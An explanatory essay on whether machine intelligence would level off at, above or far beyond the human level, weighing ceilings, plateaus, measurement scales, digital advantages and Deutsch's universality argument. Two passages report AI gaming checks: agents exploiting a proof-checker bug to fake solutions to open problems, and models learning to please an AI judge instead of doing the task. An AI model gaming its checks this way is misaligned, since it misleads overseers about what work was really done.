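# Could a superintelligent mind stop at an intermediate level? The arguments for and against a plateau in intelligence

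## What it would mean for a mind to stop getting smarter

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) say a machine has reached the human level when it performs roughly as well as a capable person on most cognitive tasks. They usually call a system superintelligent if it is far more capable than people, and than large groups of experts, at almost all of these tasks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give a rough benchmark in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. Their superintelligence would reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would need at most a tenth of the time. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether machines could get that far and, if so, where their growth would end.

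Suppose a laboratory builds a machine that can do the work of a competent engineer or doctor. A year later, with more chips and a better training method, it builds another. The new machine and all its successors might be barely better than the first, in which case machine ability levels off near the human range. Or the successors might become far more capable and level off at some much higher point, such as the level of a mind spread over a galaxy. Or they might keep improving until they reach the limits set by the laws of physics.

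### Good's argument

The debate starts with the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any person could. That machine could design a still better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Later writers call this loop, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, recursive self-improvement. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

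The philosopher Chalmers (2010) breaks the same idea into steps in *The Singularity*. The first machine that is smarter than its makers exceeds them by some margin. If skill at designing minds rises in proportion to intelligence, this machine can build a successor that beats it by at least the same margin, the successor can do likewise, and after enough rounds the result is a superintelligence. Chalmers calls the condition in that sentence the proportionality thesis and regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument. In his example of how it could fail, a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded, these gains never total more than about 21%, however many generations follow.

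Good gave a reason for intelligence to start growing, but even if the thesis holds for a long time, it doesn't specify the level at which growth would end.

### Four ways to stop

People who say that growth would stop can mean at least four things by it.

People who say a mind would stop getting smarter may mean that there is a ceiling, a level that nothing can exceed under given conditions. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses tic-tac-toe as his plainest case. Optimal strategies exist, people and programs can learn them, and no cleverer player can improve on them. Chess has a ceiling too, because a player who searched every line to the end of the game would play perfectly. But that search is far too large to carry out, so real players can only get closer to perfect play.

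A plateau is a long period in which ability hardly rises, whether or not a ceiling is near. A typist who has typed sixty words a minute for twenty years is on a plateau. Other people type faster, so the typist is some way below the limit of what human fingers can do, but ordinary practice no longer helps.

A mind might also stop by choice, because it could become more capable but doesn't want to. Someone who learns to cook well enough to feed a family and never opens another cookbook has made this kind of choice. Chalmers thinks motives, human or machine, are the most likely thing to prevent an intelligence explosion. For instance, machines smarter than people might work out that building even smarter successors is not in their interest. Hutter also considers disinclination the most likely obstacle, though he doesn't think it very likely.

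Finally, a stop can come from outside, as when a speed limiter holds a lorry at 90 kilometres an hour even though its engine could go faster. For AI, the cause might be a law, a treaty or a war that wrecks the chip factories. Genewein and colleagues list deliberate slowdown as a possible bottleneck, which accidents, misuse or a public backlash could trigger. They add that economic pressure and rivalry between countries work against a slowdown.

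A plateau, a chosen stop, an imposed stop and a ceiling all look the same on a graph, as a line that rises and then runs flat. They differ in what would make intelligence rise again. A better method could end a plateau, a change of goals could end a chosen stop, and a change of government could end an imposed one. A ceiling ends only if the conditions that created it change.

### Six ceilings

Those conditions can be as broad as the laws of logic or as narrow as one kind of computer chip, so there are many ceilings to consider. The philosopher Toby Ord lists six of them in a paper of August 2026 that is mainly about the equations such growth might follow. The list in Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, runs roughly from the highest to the lowest:

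1. Intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to gain knowledge, could lose a game in which the other side starts with too large an advantage, and might fail to predict chaotic systems or other agents.
2. Intelligence per unit of resource. With the best possible hardware and algorithms, a mind still has only so much matter and energy to work with. The solar system has one star and the galaxy has about 200 billion. A galactic mind might well be smarter than a stellar one, but it would take a very long time to assemble.
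3. The hardware paradigm. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
4. The algorithmic paradigm. The best possible neural network (the type of program behind current AI, loosely modelled on brain cells) may fall far short of the best program that could run on the same computer.
5. Training data. The records from which AI systems learn leave a great deal out, above all knowledge that nobody puts into words and knowledge that belongs to a particular context.
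6. Earlier stalls. Limitations in the AI that starts the process may halt it before any of the other limits comes into play.

A system that is getting smarter reaches the lowest of these limits first, and it may stay there. Ord therefore objects to picturing the end of an intelligence explosion as omniscience or perfect rationality. Growth could level off far below that, and explosions that begin from different systems could end at different levels. A system's size and complexity might also make it harder to improve, until it stops improving with a design still far from the best possible.

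Chalmers describes a similar trap. Designers who work in small steps may reach a design that no small change improves, even though much better designs exist. He doubts that this would keep machines near the human level, because minds can vary in an enormous number of ways, which leaves many ways to improve them, and because a designer who spots a promising but quite different design can switch to it directly.

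The training-data ceiling has its own thought experiment. Suppose someone trained a current AI system on the usual quantity of text but let it read only the science of the time before Isaac Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that the system would reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Today's systems could be in the same position towards concepts that no human has formed yet. One of the report's co-authors, Alexander Lerchner, calls this the abstraction barrier. It might hold any single system near the human level, though large groups of such systems could still go well beyond it. (No single reader of pre-Newtonian books would have arrived at relativity either. That took generations of people who ran experiments, so the thought experiment tells against learning from text alone more than it tells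 against machines.)

The lower ceilings last only as long as the conditions that create them. Engineers can move on from silicon, researchers can replace the neural network, and machines can gather their own data. The best silicon chip is a ceiling for engineers who have only silicon, but a historian looking back after silicon has been replaced will see a plateau. Genewein and colleagues list bottlenecks ranging from scarce data to the rising cost of research, but leave open which would halt progress for years and which would only slow it.

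### A level without a unit

Any talk of higher and lower levels of intelligence assumes a scale, but intelligence has no agreed unit. Chess shows how much depends on the choice of unit. Players have Elo ratings, which go up when they win and down when they lose. Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which the ratio between two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. On the standard Elo scale, each 400-point gap between players multiplies the odds by ten.

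Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 50 points a year for 24 years. Its rating rises in a straight line, by 1,200 points in all, while its odds of winning (leaving draws aside) grow exponentially, from even to a thousand to one. The same games could therefore be reported as steady progress or as an explosion, depending on the scale. Diminishing returns, where each further unit of effort buys a smaller gain than the last, can also appear on one scale and not on another. Chalmers concedes that this problem affects Good's argument, since for any measure of intelligence on which the argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. He relies instead on measures that match people's ordinary sense of what is much smarter than what.

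Some measures are more misleading because they rise to infinity when the ability they measure only reaches its maximum. Engineers often describe a machine by its mean time between failures. A machine that does one task an hour and gets 99% of them right fails about once in 100 hours. At 99.9% it fails about once in 1,000 hours, and at 100% the mean time between failures is infinite. Ord uses this measure to show that an infinite value can simply mean 100% reliability, which is useful but not paradoxical. Hutter gets the same effect by rescaling chess scores. If play is scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect, and every score *I* is replaced with 1/(1 − *I*), the new score goes to infinity as play approaches perfection. Hutter finds the original scale more faithful, since a program that scores 0.001 higher on it plays only a tiny bit better.

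Ord extends the warning to one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, the time horizon published by the evaluation group METR. The time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer work in METR's test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

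Hutter and the computer scientist Shane Legg have proposed a measure of intelligence for any kind of mind. It averages an agent's performance over all the tasks that a computer could in principle set, giving simpler tasks more weight. Scores fall between 0 and 1, and a theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, so intelligence has a ceiling on this definition. But no computer can calculate the score or run AIXI, and the definition leaves it unclear where people fall on the scale. Hutter doubts that they are already near the top but says he cannot rule it out.

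A ceiling on ability doesn't depend on the units used to measure it. Nobody can beat a perfect tic-tac-toe player, however the game is scored. A plateau, however, means that further gains have become so small that they hardly count, and whether they look that small can depend entirely on the choice of scale. A curve that flattens on one test is therefore weak evidence of a plateau until someone has checked that the test still had harder questions left.

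### The objection that intelligence is not one thing

Some critics doubt that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, whatever the units. In the WIRED essay *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless phrase. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Nobody knows how to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Kelly thinks each kind of thinking has its own limit, and that a mind built to do everything will always lose to specialists. He expects machines to beat people at many things, but no single machine to beat them at everything, just as no machine today outdoes an average human body at everything it does. Kelly also asks what evidence there is that people are not already at the maximum, though he partly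 admits that this question assumes the single scale he rejects.

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis raises a related complaint. He says Bostrom's case depends on intelligence being a single quantity that could grow almost without bound, though nobody has a useful measure of it even across animals. Speed and memory do have units, but more speed only saves time, since a machine ten times slower can do the same things in ten times as long. Davis also questions whether more intelligence must bring more power. Brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, but no animal gained much control over the world. A superintelligence might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse, smarter but without much more control over the world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute,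 a research group that shares many of Bostrom's worries, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom had never said intelligence could be infinite or bring omnipotence.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make a newer version of the objection in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that human intelligence is itself specialised, because evolution shaped it for survival in the physical world. In their view, even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is not good at chess, since computers play far better. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk object that the brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited amounts of all three, and so can handle only a small fraction of possible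 problems. If they are right, a stop at the human level looks less likely, because human performance would not be a special point on any task and there would be no particular reason for machines to stop there.

In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a companion page to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that intelligence is not a single quantity and that AI may run into bottlenecks and plateaus. But they argue that one kind of mind can still be clearly more intelligent than another, as people are compared with chimpanzees, and that none of these complications implies a limit near the human range.

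That reply seems sound. One athlete can outrun and outthrow another without anyone deciding how to add seconds to metres. Kelly's point about specialists is also much weaker if a superintelligence can be a collective, as Genewein and colleagues allow, because a million specialists working together would then count as a superintelligence. But the objection does undermine the idea that all abilities must stop growing at once. Chalmers shows that Good's argument does not need general intelligence. It needs one ability that helps to create more of itself, perhaps programming, and another ability worth caring about that increases with it. We do not know how many abilities would increase with programming, and some could keep growing long after others had stopped.

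There are four main views on where growth in intelligence would end. Some writers hold that the human level is only the point evolution had reached, and that machines will go straight past it. The physicist David Deutsch argues that human minds can already understand anything that can be understood, so machines might think faster than people but never more deeply. Others expect better thinking to stop bringing much benefit before long, because the world is partly random and experiments take time. A few think that a sufficiently capable mind might have all the intelligence its goals require and stop improving itself.

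## The view that human intelligence is not a natural stopping point

Bostrom compares machine intelligence to a train that runs through "Humanville Station" without stopping. In a 2015 talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he imagines engineers taking many years to build a machine as clever as a mouse, many more to match a chimpanzee, and longer still to match a dim human being. In this scenario, the machine overtakes the physicist Edward Witten moments later. Bostrom thinks the gap between the dullest person and the cleverest, though it looks wide to people, is a small part of a much longer scale, partly because human and chimpanzee brains differ so little.

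On this view, the limits of a biological brain set the level of human intelligence, and machines don't have those limits. If machines stopped improving just as they reached that level, it would be a coincidence that needed explaining.

### Limits that belong to brains

*Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of the online book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, describes the human level as an accident of evolution. The brain can't grow too large because a baby's skull has to fit through the birth canal, and it has to run on the food a person can find. Its neurons are also slow. By Bostrom's figures, a neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, and signals travel along axons, the fibres that link neurons, at no more than 100 metres a second. A person also has only one lifetime to learn in, and each new surgeon has to learn the skill from the beginning.

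A computer can fill a warehouse and take its power from the grid. A transistor, the tiny switch inside a chip, flips billions of times a second, roughly ten million times as often as a neuron fires. Signals between computers can travel at the speed of light, about three million times as fast as signals in an axon. Physics limits computers too, but those limits are much higher.

The research group AI Impacts (2022) sets out a more careful version of the argument. Human brains prove that human-level intelligence is physically possible, though strictly the proof is the whole human population, because no single brain can do every job as well as the best person at it. Nobody knows of a reason to think that brains are near the limit of possible intelligence, and machines have some built-in advantages. So minds better than human ones are very likely possible.

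Something can be physically possible and still be beyond anyone's ability to build. For example, no engineer could ever recreate the exact arrangement of water in Niagara Falls ten minutes ago, even though it existed. AI Impacts sees no such obstacle to building better minds, because existing methods already produce many human-like abilities and anyone who succeeded would own something worth at least as much as the world's labour market.

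The weak point of this view is its premise that nobody knows of a reason for intelligence to stop at the human level, which is an absence of argument. AI Impacts says it has seen no careful accounting of how much room there is above people. There is hardly any on some tasks. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and they choose lunch from a menu or write down a phone number about as well as anything could. A machine can only do these things faster or more cheaply. The case for going beyond the human level rests on tasks like winning at Go, where people turned out to be far below the best possible performance.

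Nobody expected cars to top out at the speed of a galloping horse, because lungs and tendons limit horses but not engines. Similarly, chip physics, budgets and algorithms may all limit machine intelligence, but they are unrelated to biological limits on human intelligence, such as the size of the birth canal. This doesn't mean that machines will reach the human level. But if they do, stopping exactly there would look like a coincidence, unless something connects the limits of machines to the abilities of people.

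### Six advantages of being digital

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones, all of which grow as computers improve. They matter in different ways. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his three forms of superintelligence: a mind that does what people do but faster, a collective of many smaller minds, and a mind of higher quality, which can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot. Sorted by what each would mainly add, the six look like this:

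| Advantage | What it allows | What it mainly adds |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | A system takes in several books in seconds | Speed |
| Processing speed | More computing power buys faster thinking, or more lines of thought at once | Speed and numbers |
| Working memory and storage | A system keeps far more in view at once and memorises large parts of the internet | Perhaps quality |
| Substrate independence | A program moves to a faster or more efficient computer, possibly while it is running | Speed |
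| Exact copying | Each copy starts with everything the original has learned | Numbers |
| Shared experience | What happens to one copy can train all the others | Numbers, perhaps quality |

Most of the advantages on this list are in speed or numbers. Larger working memory is the most likely to improve the quality of thought. A person weighing fifty facts against each other has to do it in pieces, on paper, and may never notice a pattern that shows up only when all fifty are considered together. Shared experience might also help, since a mind that had lived through a thousand careers could see links that no specialist would. But it's possible that a patient person with enough paper and time would reach the same thoughts, in which case these two advantages are also just advantages in speed.

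According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom thinks the three forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly but not in what they can eventually do, because each could create the others. For example, a mind that was only fast could use its extra time to design a better one.

Genewein and colleagues also report a counterargument. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence points out that people can think far more than they can say. Speech is so slow that they have to reduce the world to compact ideas before they can plan or explain anything. On this account, that limitation is part of what makes people intelligent. A machine that can send and receive everything may never need such ideas, and so may never form them. Training on human text seems to pass on at least some human abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear whether that is enough.

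### A year of thought in 53 minutes

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another companion page to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that machines running on hardware that existed in 2025 could think 10,000 times faster than people. At that speed, a year of human thought would take about 53 minutes and a forty-year career about 35 hours. The machine would wait the equivalent of 28 hours for a person who took ten seconds to answer a question, and 27 years for a laboratory test that ran for a day.

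The figure of 10,000 comes from comparing the speeds of transistors and neurons. Transistors switch at least a billion times a second, and the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second, a ratio of ten million. Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that a machine needs 1,000 sequential switching steps to match a single neural spike, which reduces the ratio to 10,000. They think this allowance is generous, and they offer the result as a lower bound on what physics permits. They don't claim that anyone knows how to build such a machine.

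A critic would first object that the 1,000 steps cover passing on the information in a spike, but not the processing that determines whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that scientists have no agreed figure for this processing. They would be surprised if it took well over a thousand further sequential steps, because biology tends to do many things in parallel. If it took exactly a thousand, the advantage would fall to 5,000. If it took around 100,000, the advantage would be about 100, and at ten million it would vanish.

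Transistor switching speed is also a poor guide to how fast a computer thinks. Chips spend much of their time moving data, and Genewein and colleagues warn that as AI models grow, this can take longer than the calculations. Yudkowsky and Soares assume in their calculation that much of the work can be wired directly into the circuits, and they acknowledge that the simplest brain of that kind, with all its rules fixed in hardware, could not learn.

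These criticisms of the number are fair, but the conclusion can hold even if the number is far off. At a hundredth of the estimated speed, the machine would still do a year's thinking in under four days. But a speed estimate can't show whether the thoughts are any better. Davis's point that a slower machine can do the same things in more time applies as much at 10,000 times human speed as at ten times.

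### Individuals may stop where groups do not

Genewein and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to level off around the human level, at least if groups of AI systems working together count as well as single systems. They expect diminishing returns or hard limits on computing power to determine where growth ends. The qualification about groups matters because single systems could still level off near the human level while groups keep improving.

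Suppose every AI system stays at the human level permanently. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient programs, grows about tenfold a year. If that growth continued for a decade, ten billion copies of a system could run for every one running today, which is more than the number of people on Earth. Each copy might also think much faster than a person. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that the copies together would fall short of superintelligence, even if none of them were a genius.

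How much a large group of minds could achieve depends on the task. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone who worked ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. Large organisations can also be slow to respond. If a thief takes chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can react at once, but Target as a company takes months or years to think about theft. Machines that share information quickly should have shorter delays.

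Groups of AI copies might suffer more from sameness than human groups, which gain both from dividing up work and from bringing together people who know different things. A million copies of one program can divide up work automatically, but Genewein and colleagues leave open how much the copies would benefit from differences in knowledge. They also leave open whether groups of AIs could do most research and development or only a narrow set of tasks. They are therefore much more confident about what machines could do together than about whether any one machine would think better than a person.

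### Learning from people

The coincidence argument fails if something limits machines to the human level, as their training might. The systems behind chatbots start by learning to predict text that people wrote. *Echo* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, warns that imitating a fixed record limits a system to the abilities of the people who produced the record. A plateau at the human level would then be unsurprising. Lerchner's abstraction barrier is a deeper version of this worry, about concepts rather than skill.

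Chess experiments show that a model trained to imitate human players can become stronger than them, up to a point. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models to predict the next move in games from an online chess site. The models saw only lists of moves, never a board or the rules. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000 and another from players rated up to 1300, and both reached a rating of about 1500. But a third, which learned from players rated up to 1500, did not become stronger than the players it learned from.

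The improvement came from a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely move. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a model that reproduces the full mix of its teachers' moves cannot beat the best of them, because its play is an average of theirs. At a very low temperature, however, the model almost always plays the move its teachers would choose most often. Weak players make different mistakes, so each mistake is uncommon and the model rarely plays it. The effect requires varied training data, and it did not appear when the data was less varied.

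In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got a more dramatic result by simulating experts who each knew only 20% of a set of invented facts and got the rest wrong at random. A model that learned from 100 of these experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the experts' correct answers agreed while their errors varied. A model can also gain by relying on experts where they know most, or by combining what different experts know. If one expert knows who somebody's mother is and another knows where that woman was born, the model can work out the mother's birthplace even though neither expert could.

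But voting doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistake. Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts often have the same misconceptions. Experts sometimes do too. Physicists before Einstein were wrong about time in the same way, and polling them would not have corrected the error. Imitation can therefore make a machine better than any one person while leaving it with the errors that a whole civilisation shares.

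Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI trained to predict human writing could become smarter than humans. In *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, they imagine an AI that has read only texts from before 1601 and has to predict what the astronomer Tycho Brahe will write in his journal. Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night but never found the law behind its path. The AI would have to know how planets move to predict his entries really well. Human records contain traces of things their writers never understood, so a perfect predictor of people would have to be smarter than they are.

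The example shows that human text does not set a limit in principle, but not that training would find the law, since a rough rule of thumb might predict the journal nearly as well. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves cite studies in which language models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies failed to apply Newton's mechanics. When they drafted the page in early 2025, they judged that current models could not quite exceed their teachers. They later added that AI had begun to outdo mathematicians in some ways, and by 2026 it was settling open mathematical problems.

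### Learning from results

A system can avoid the limits of human examples if it can try things and find out whether they worked. The Go program AlphaGo learned partly from human games and beat the best players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It played against itself, with the rules determining who won, and became stronger than AlphaGo. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) describes the same approach in mathematics, where Google DeepMind's AlphaProof practised on millions of problems while a program called Lean checked its proofs.

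Language models now learn in a similar way. *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its R1 model. The company took an existing model, gave it many hard problems, and trained it to do more of what led to right answers and less of what led to wrong ones. People still had to supply problems with checkable answers, but nobody had to show the model how to solve them.

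A machine can generate endless practice material for itself, but naive training on its own output can make it stop improving or get worse. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* therefore argues that trustworthy ways to tell good output from bad are scarce, rather than text. Yudkowsky and Soares add, in *But won't we run out of data*, that people learn from far less data than AI does, and on about 100 watts of power. They expect a shortage of text to hold progress back only until someone finds a method that needs less of it.

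Many important tasks cannot be graded automatically. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, find that mathematics and code are the easy cases, because a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code. Creative writing may be good in several ways, and the effects of a long series of actions may take time to appear. AI judges can grade such tasks, but they only approximate what people want, and a model under training can learn to get high scores from the judge instead of doing the task well. If the model, its judge and its practice tasks all adapt to one another, training scores can rise while real ability stalls.

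The human-data argument gives a reason to expect a plateau near the human level, but only for some abilities. Human examples set no limit on abilities whose results can be tested against the world or by a proof checker. If people have to judge the results, machines could level off at about the point where people can no longer tell better from worse. In strategy, law or much of medicine, that plateau might last a long time.

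Carlini recommends wide margins of error on any predicted limit to language models. Physical laws explain why nobody can reach the Moon by building taller towers or better balloons, but no known law similarly limits language models. Critics have predicted several limits that the models would never pass, including the quality of their training data, and the models have passed some of them. In March 2025, Carlini still suspected that some fundamental obstacle would turn up, though he had no idea what it would be.

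### Builders at the limit of their own ability

Machines could also stall near the human level because people build them. Researchers know what a competent answer looks like and can correct a machine that falls short of it, but they run out of corrections as the machine approaches their own level. A cleverer species would presumably have the same problem at a higher level, so the stopping point would depend on the builders' ability and would not be a coincidence.

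Genewein and colleagues discuss a closely related difficulty, the evaluation problem. Nobody knows how to design a practical test of general intelligence that still works above the human level. Comparison with human answers no longer helps at that level, and pursuing open-ended goals such as scientific progress yields feedback only rarely. Attempts to improve AI could stall because nobody can tell which changes are improvements.

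However, builders don't always need to match the ability of what they build. The IBM programmers behind the chess computer Deep Blue could not play nearly as well as it did, but they could see who had won. Here again, a clear result made up for the limits of the builders' own judgement.

The other reply is that the builders would change, because a machine that can do a researcher's job can join the research, and so can its copies. Genewein and colleagues think that machines no better than people at AI research would still plausibly speed it up, simply by being more numerous and faster, until something else limited progress. They describe three ways AI could improve AI: by writing better programs and designing better chips, by producing knowledge and data for later systems to learn from, and by dividing up work so that specialists can emerge. As a human example of specialization, they say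 that Einstein could not have produced general relativity if he had had to grow his own food.

If machines take part in AI research and improve as a result, the researchers become more capable, and a slowdown caused by their limits would occur at a higher level of intelligence. The slowdown would become permanent only if progress stopped before machines became useful researchers, or if the machine researchers, like the human ones, could not recognise something better than themselves.

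Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, and other agents used it to "solve" open problems. But some agents noticed, told the others that this was cheating, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. They had no power to stop the cheats, but the researchers who ran the experiment thought that with such power the agents could have contained the cheating themselves.

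## The view that human minds can already understand anything

Most of the advantages that digital minds have over people are in speed or numbers. David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks no other kind is possible. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can already understand anything any mind could. In his view, a machine might think a million times faster than a person and remember a million times as much, but it would never have an idea that people were inherently unable to follow.

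Deutsch therefore denies that anything could be qualitatively superior to people, meaning able to think thoughts that people could not reach even with more time, memory or copies of themselves. In his view, people have already reached the ceiling on kinds of thought.

### Universal computers

A pocket calculator does only the sums its makers built into it. But some machines can do any calculation that any other computer can do, given the right program and enough memory. They need only a few simple abilities, such as reading a symbol, replacing it with another and choosing the next step based on what they have read. Computer scientists call such machines universal, or Turing-complete, after the mathematician Alan Turing.

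The science fiction writer Greg Egan gives an everyday example in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). He says that if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day, his 1988 Amiga home computer could do anything his 2008 iMac could do, except respond to outside events in real time.

Deutsch thinks this holds for brains as well. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form, he describes universality as a property of the laws of physics. Given enough time and memory, a program on a general-purpose computer could imitate anything a physical object does, in any amount of detail. A brain is a physical object, so some program could do everything a brain does.

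Anyone with a pencil can carry out the simple steps of a universal machine, so a brain is universal too and could in principle run any program that a machine or an alien runs. Deutsch told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, that this leaves only speed and memory as limits on human hardware, and that people can add to both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

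Deutsch argues that even if an alien brain had a special part for some kind of insight that people lack, people could still gain that insight. The part could only send signals and adjust chemicals, as other parts of a brain do. An artificial device could compute the same signals and adjustments, and a person fitted with it would then have the insight.

### From computing anything to explaining anything

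A phone is a universal computer, but nobody thinks a phone can understand everything. Deutsch therefore also has to claim that explaining is universal in the way computing is.

By explaining, Deutsch means guessing how and why things happen and then looking for faults in the guesses. He thinks this ability comes all at once. For comparison, Roman numerals keep needing new symbols as numbers get larger, but ten digits whose value depends on their place are enough to write a whole number of any size. Deutsch thinks human thought made a similar jump, so that a mind that can create explanations at all can create any explanation. He calls such a mind a universal explainer.

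Deutsch's main argument for the claim is a reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch argues that if people merely lack speed or memory, they can use computers, as they have long used pencil and paper. If no amount of speed or memory would help, part of the world is inexplicable, and Deutsch thinks believing that is no better than believing in the supernatural.

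The second option is too quick. Rees can say that the explanation exists and that some minds could grasp it, though human minds could not. Quantum theory is not supernatural just because chimpanzees can't follow it. Deutsch would answer that people can explain things and chimpanzees can't, with nothing in between, but this assumes the claim he set out to support. He writes that further levels between a thinking machine and a universal explainer are conceivable, but that he knows of no plausible argument for them and tentatively assumes there are none.

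Egan reaches a similar conclusion by analogy with his two computers. He suspects that people crossed a threshold when they mastered abstract reasoning, which put them on an equal footing with any other being that has mastered it. In his fiction, all minds face the same basic computing bottlenecks. He says that aliens with a billion-year head start would have plenty to tell us, but that people could understand it with enough patience and "a very large notebook".

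There is some evidence for a threshold. The online essay *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?* argues that without one, other animals would often baffle people. We would see octopuses carry out long sequences of actions that somehow worked, and we would be fundamentally unable to understand why. In practice, people seem to work it out every time. This is weak evidence, though, because octopuses want food and safety, which makes their successes easy to recognise, and being able to follow simpler minds doesn't show that we could follow more complex ones.

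### Reach in principle and reach in practice

The simplest objection is that universality ignores time and memory. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) argues that Deutsch confuses what a mind could do in theory with how well it performs. Two computers can both be Turing-complete even if one takes a second to do a job and the other takes a century. Strictly speaking, no real computer or brain is universal, because a universal machine has unlimited memory.

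Deutsch's own example of the problem is the travelling salesman, who wants the shortest round trip through a number of towns. With 20 towns there are about 60 million billion possible round trips, and a computer that checked a billion a second would take about two years. With 30 towns it would take about 10,000 times the age of the universe. Cleverer methods can handle 30 towns, but Deutsch accepts that people could never solve many problems of this type in the time available.

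He therefore concedes that, in practice, people can run only the programs that their speed and memory allow, but he thinks they can raise those limits as far as any other being can. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain so easily. Nobody yet knows how to do it, and if machines get extra memory centuries before brains do, people will be far behind machines for those centuries.

A harder problem for Deutsch is that being able to run a program doesn't mean being able to find it. A reader of Egan's interview pointed out that two chess programs of the time, Chessmaster and Rybka, ran on the same hardware, yet Rybka was about 400 Elo points stronger, which means odds of roughly ten to one. A Chessmaster owner's computer could play at Rybka's level, but only if the owner had the Rybka program.

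In principle, anyone can find any program by trying them all in order of length. But there are more possible programs of 300 bits, or about 38 typed characters, than there are atoms in the observable universe. Deutsch would say that people don't search like this, but make guesses informed by what they know and throw out the bad ones. That is a fair description of science, but it doesn't show that people could reach every good idea this way.

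More than a fifth of American adults fall in the lowest band of a national literacy survey and can't add up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked Deutsch whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said that, brain damage aside, they lack only software, meaning knowledge and interests, and that they could learn the subject if they also took on the culture it belongs to. He has a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives never expected to learn a new language, but learned one quickly when they were forced to emigrate.

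Patel replied that identical twins who grow up in different families still have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that parents might respond, without knowing it, to some trait that the twins share and nobody has measured. This is possible, but it makes his view very hard to test. If any failure to understand can be put down to a lack of interest or to an unknown feature of someone's upbringing, no failure will ever count against him. (He told Patel that his related claim, that all interesting problems are soluble, is philosophical and that no experiment could refute it.)

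### Vinge's dog

Explaining might also come in degrees. Patel gave the example of a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle, having never seen another cat do so. It looks as if the cat has had an idea and tested it. Deutsch thinks the cat is running a very sophisticated inherited program, as a wolf does when it dodges trees it has never seen, and that the same program would make the next cat do the same thing. In his view, a cat can escape from danger but can't tell a story about it, and telling a story is the same kind of activity as explaining.

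Deutsch would also guess that an ape's brain could run a human mind, if someone could make the necessary changes neuron by neuron. This is awkward for him, because if the ape's hardware is already good enough, then universal hardware alone doesn't give a creature understanding, and the difference between apes and people lies in the program. The theory of computation doesn't rule out another program as far above ours as ours is above the ape's, so only the claim that explaining is all or nothing rules it out.

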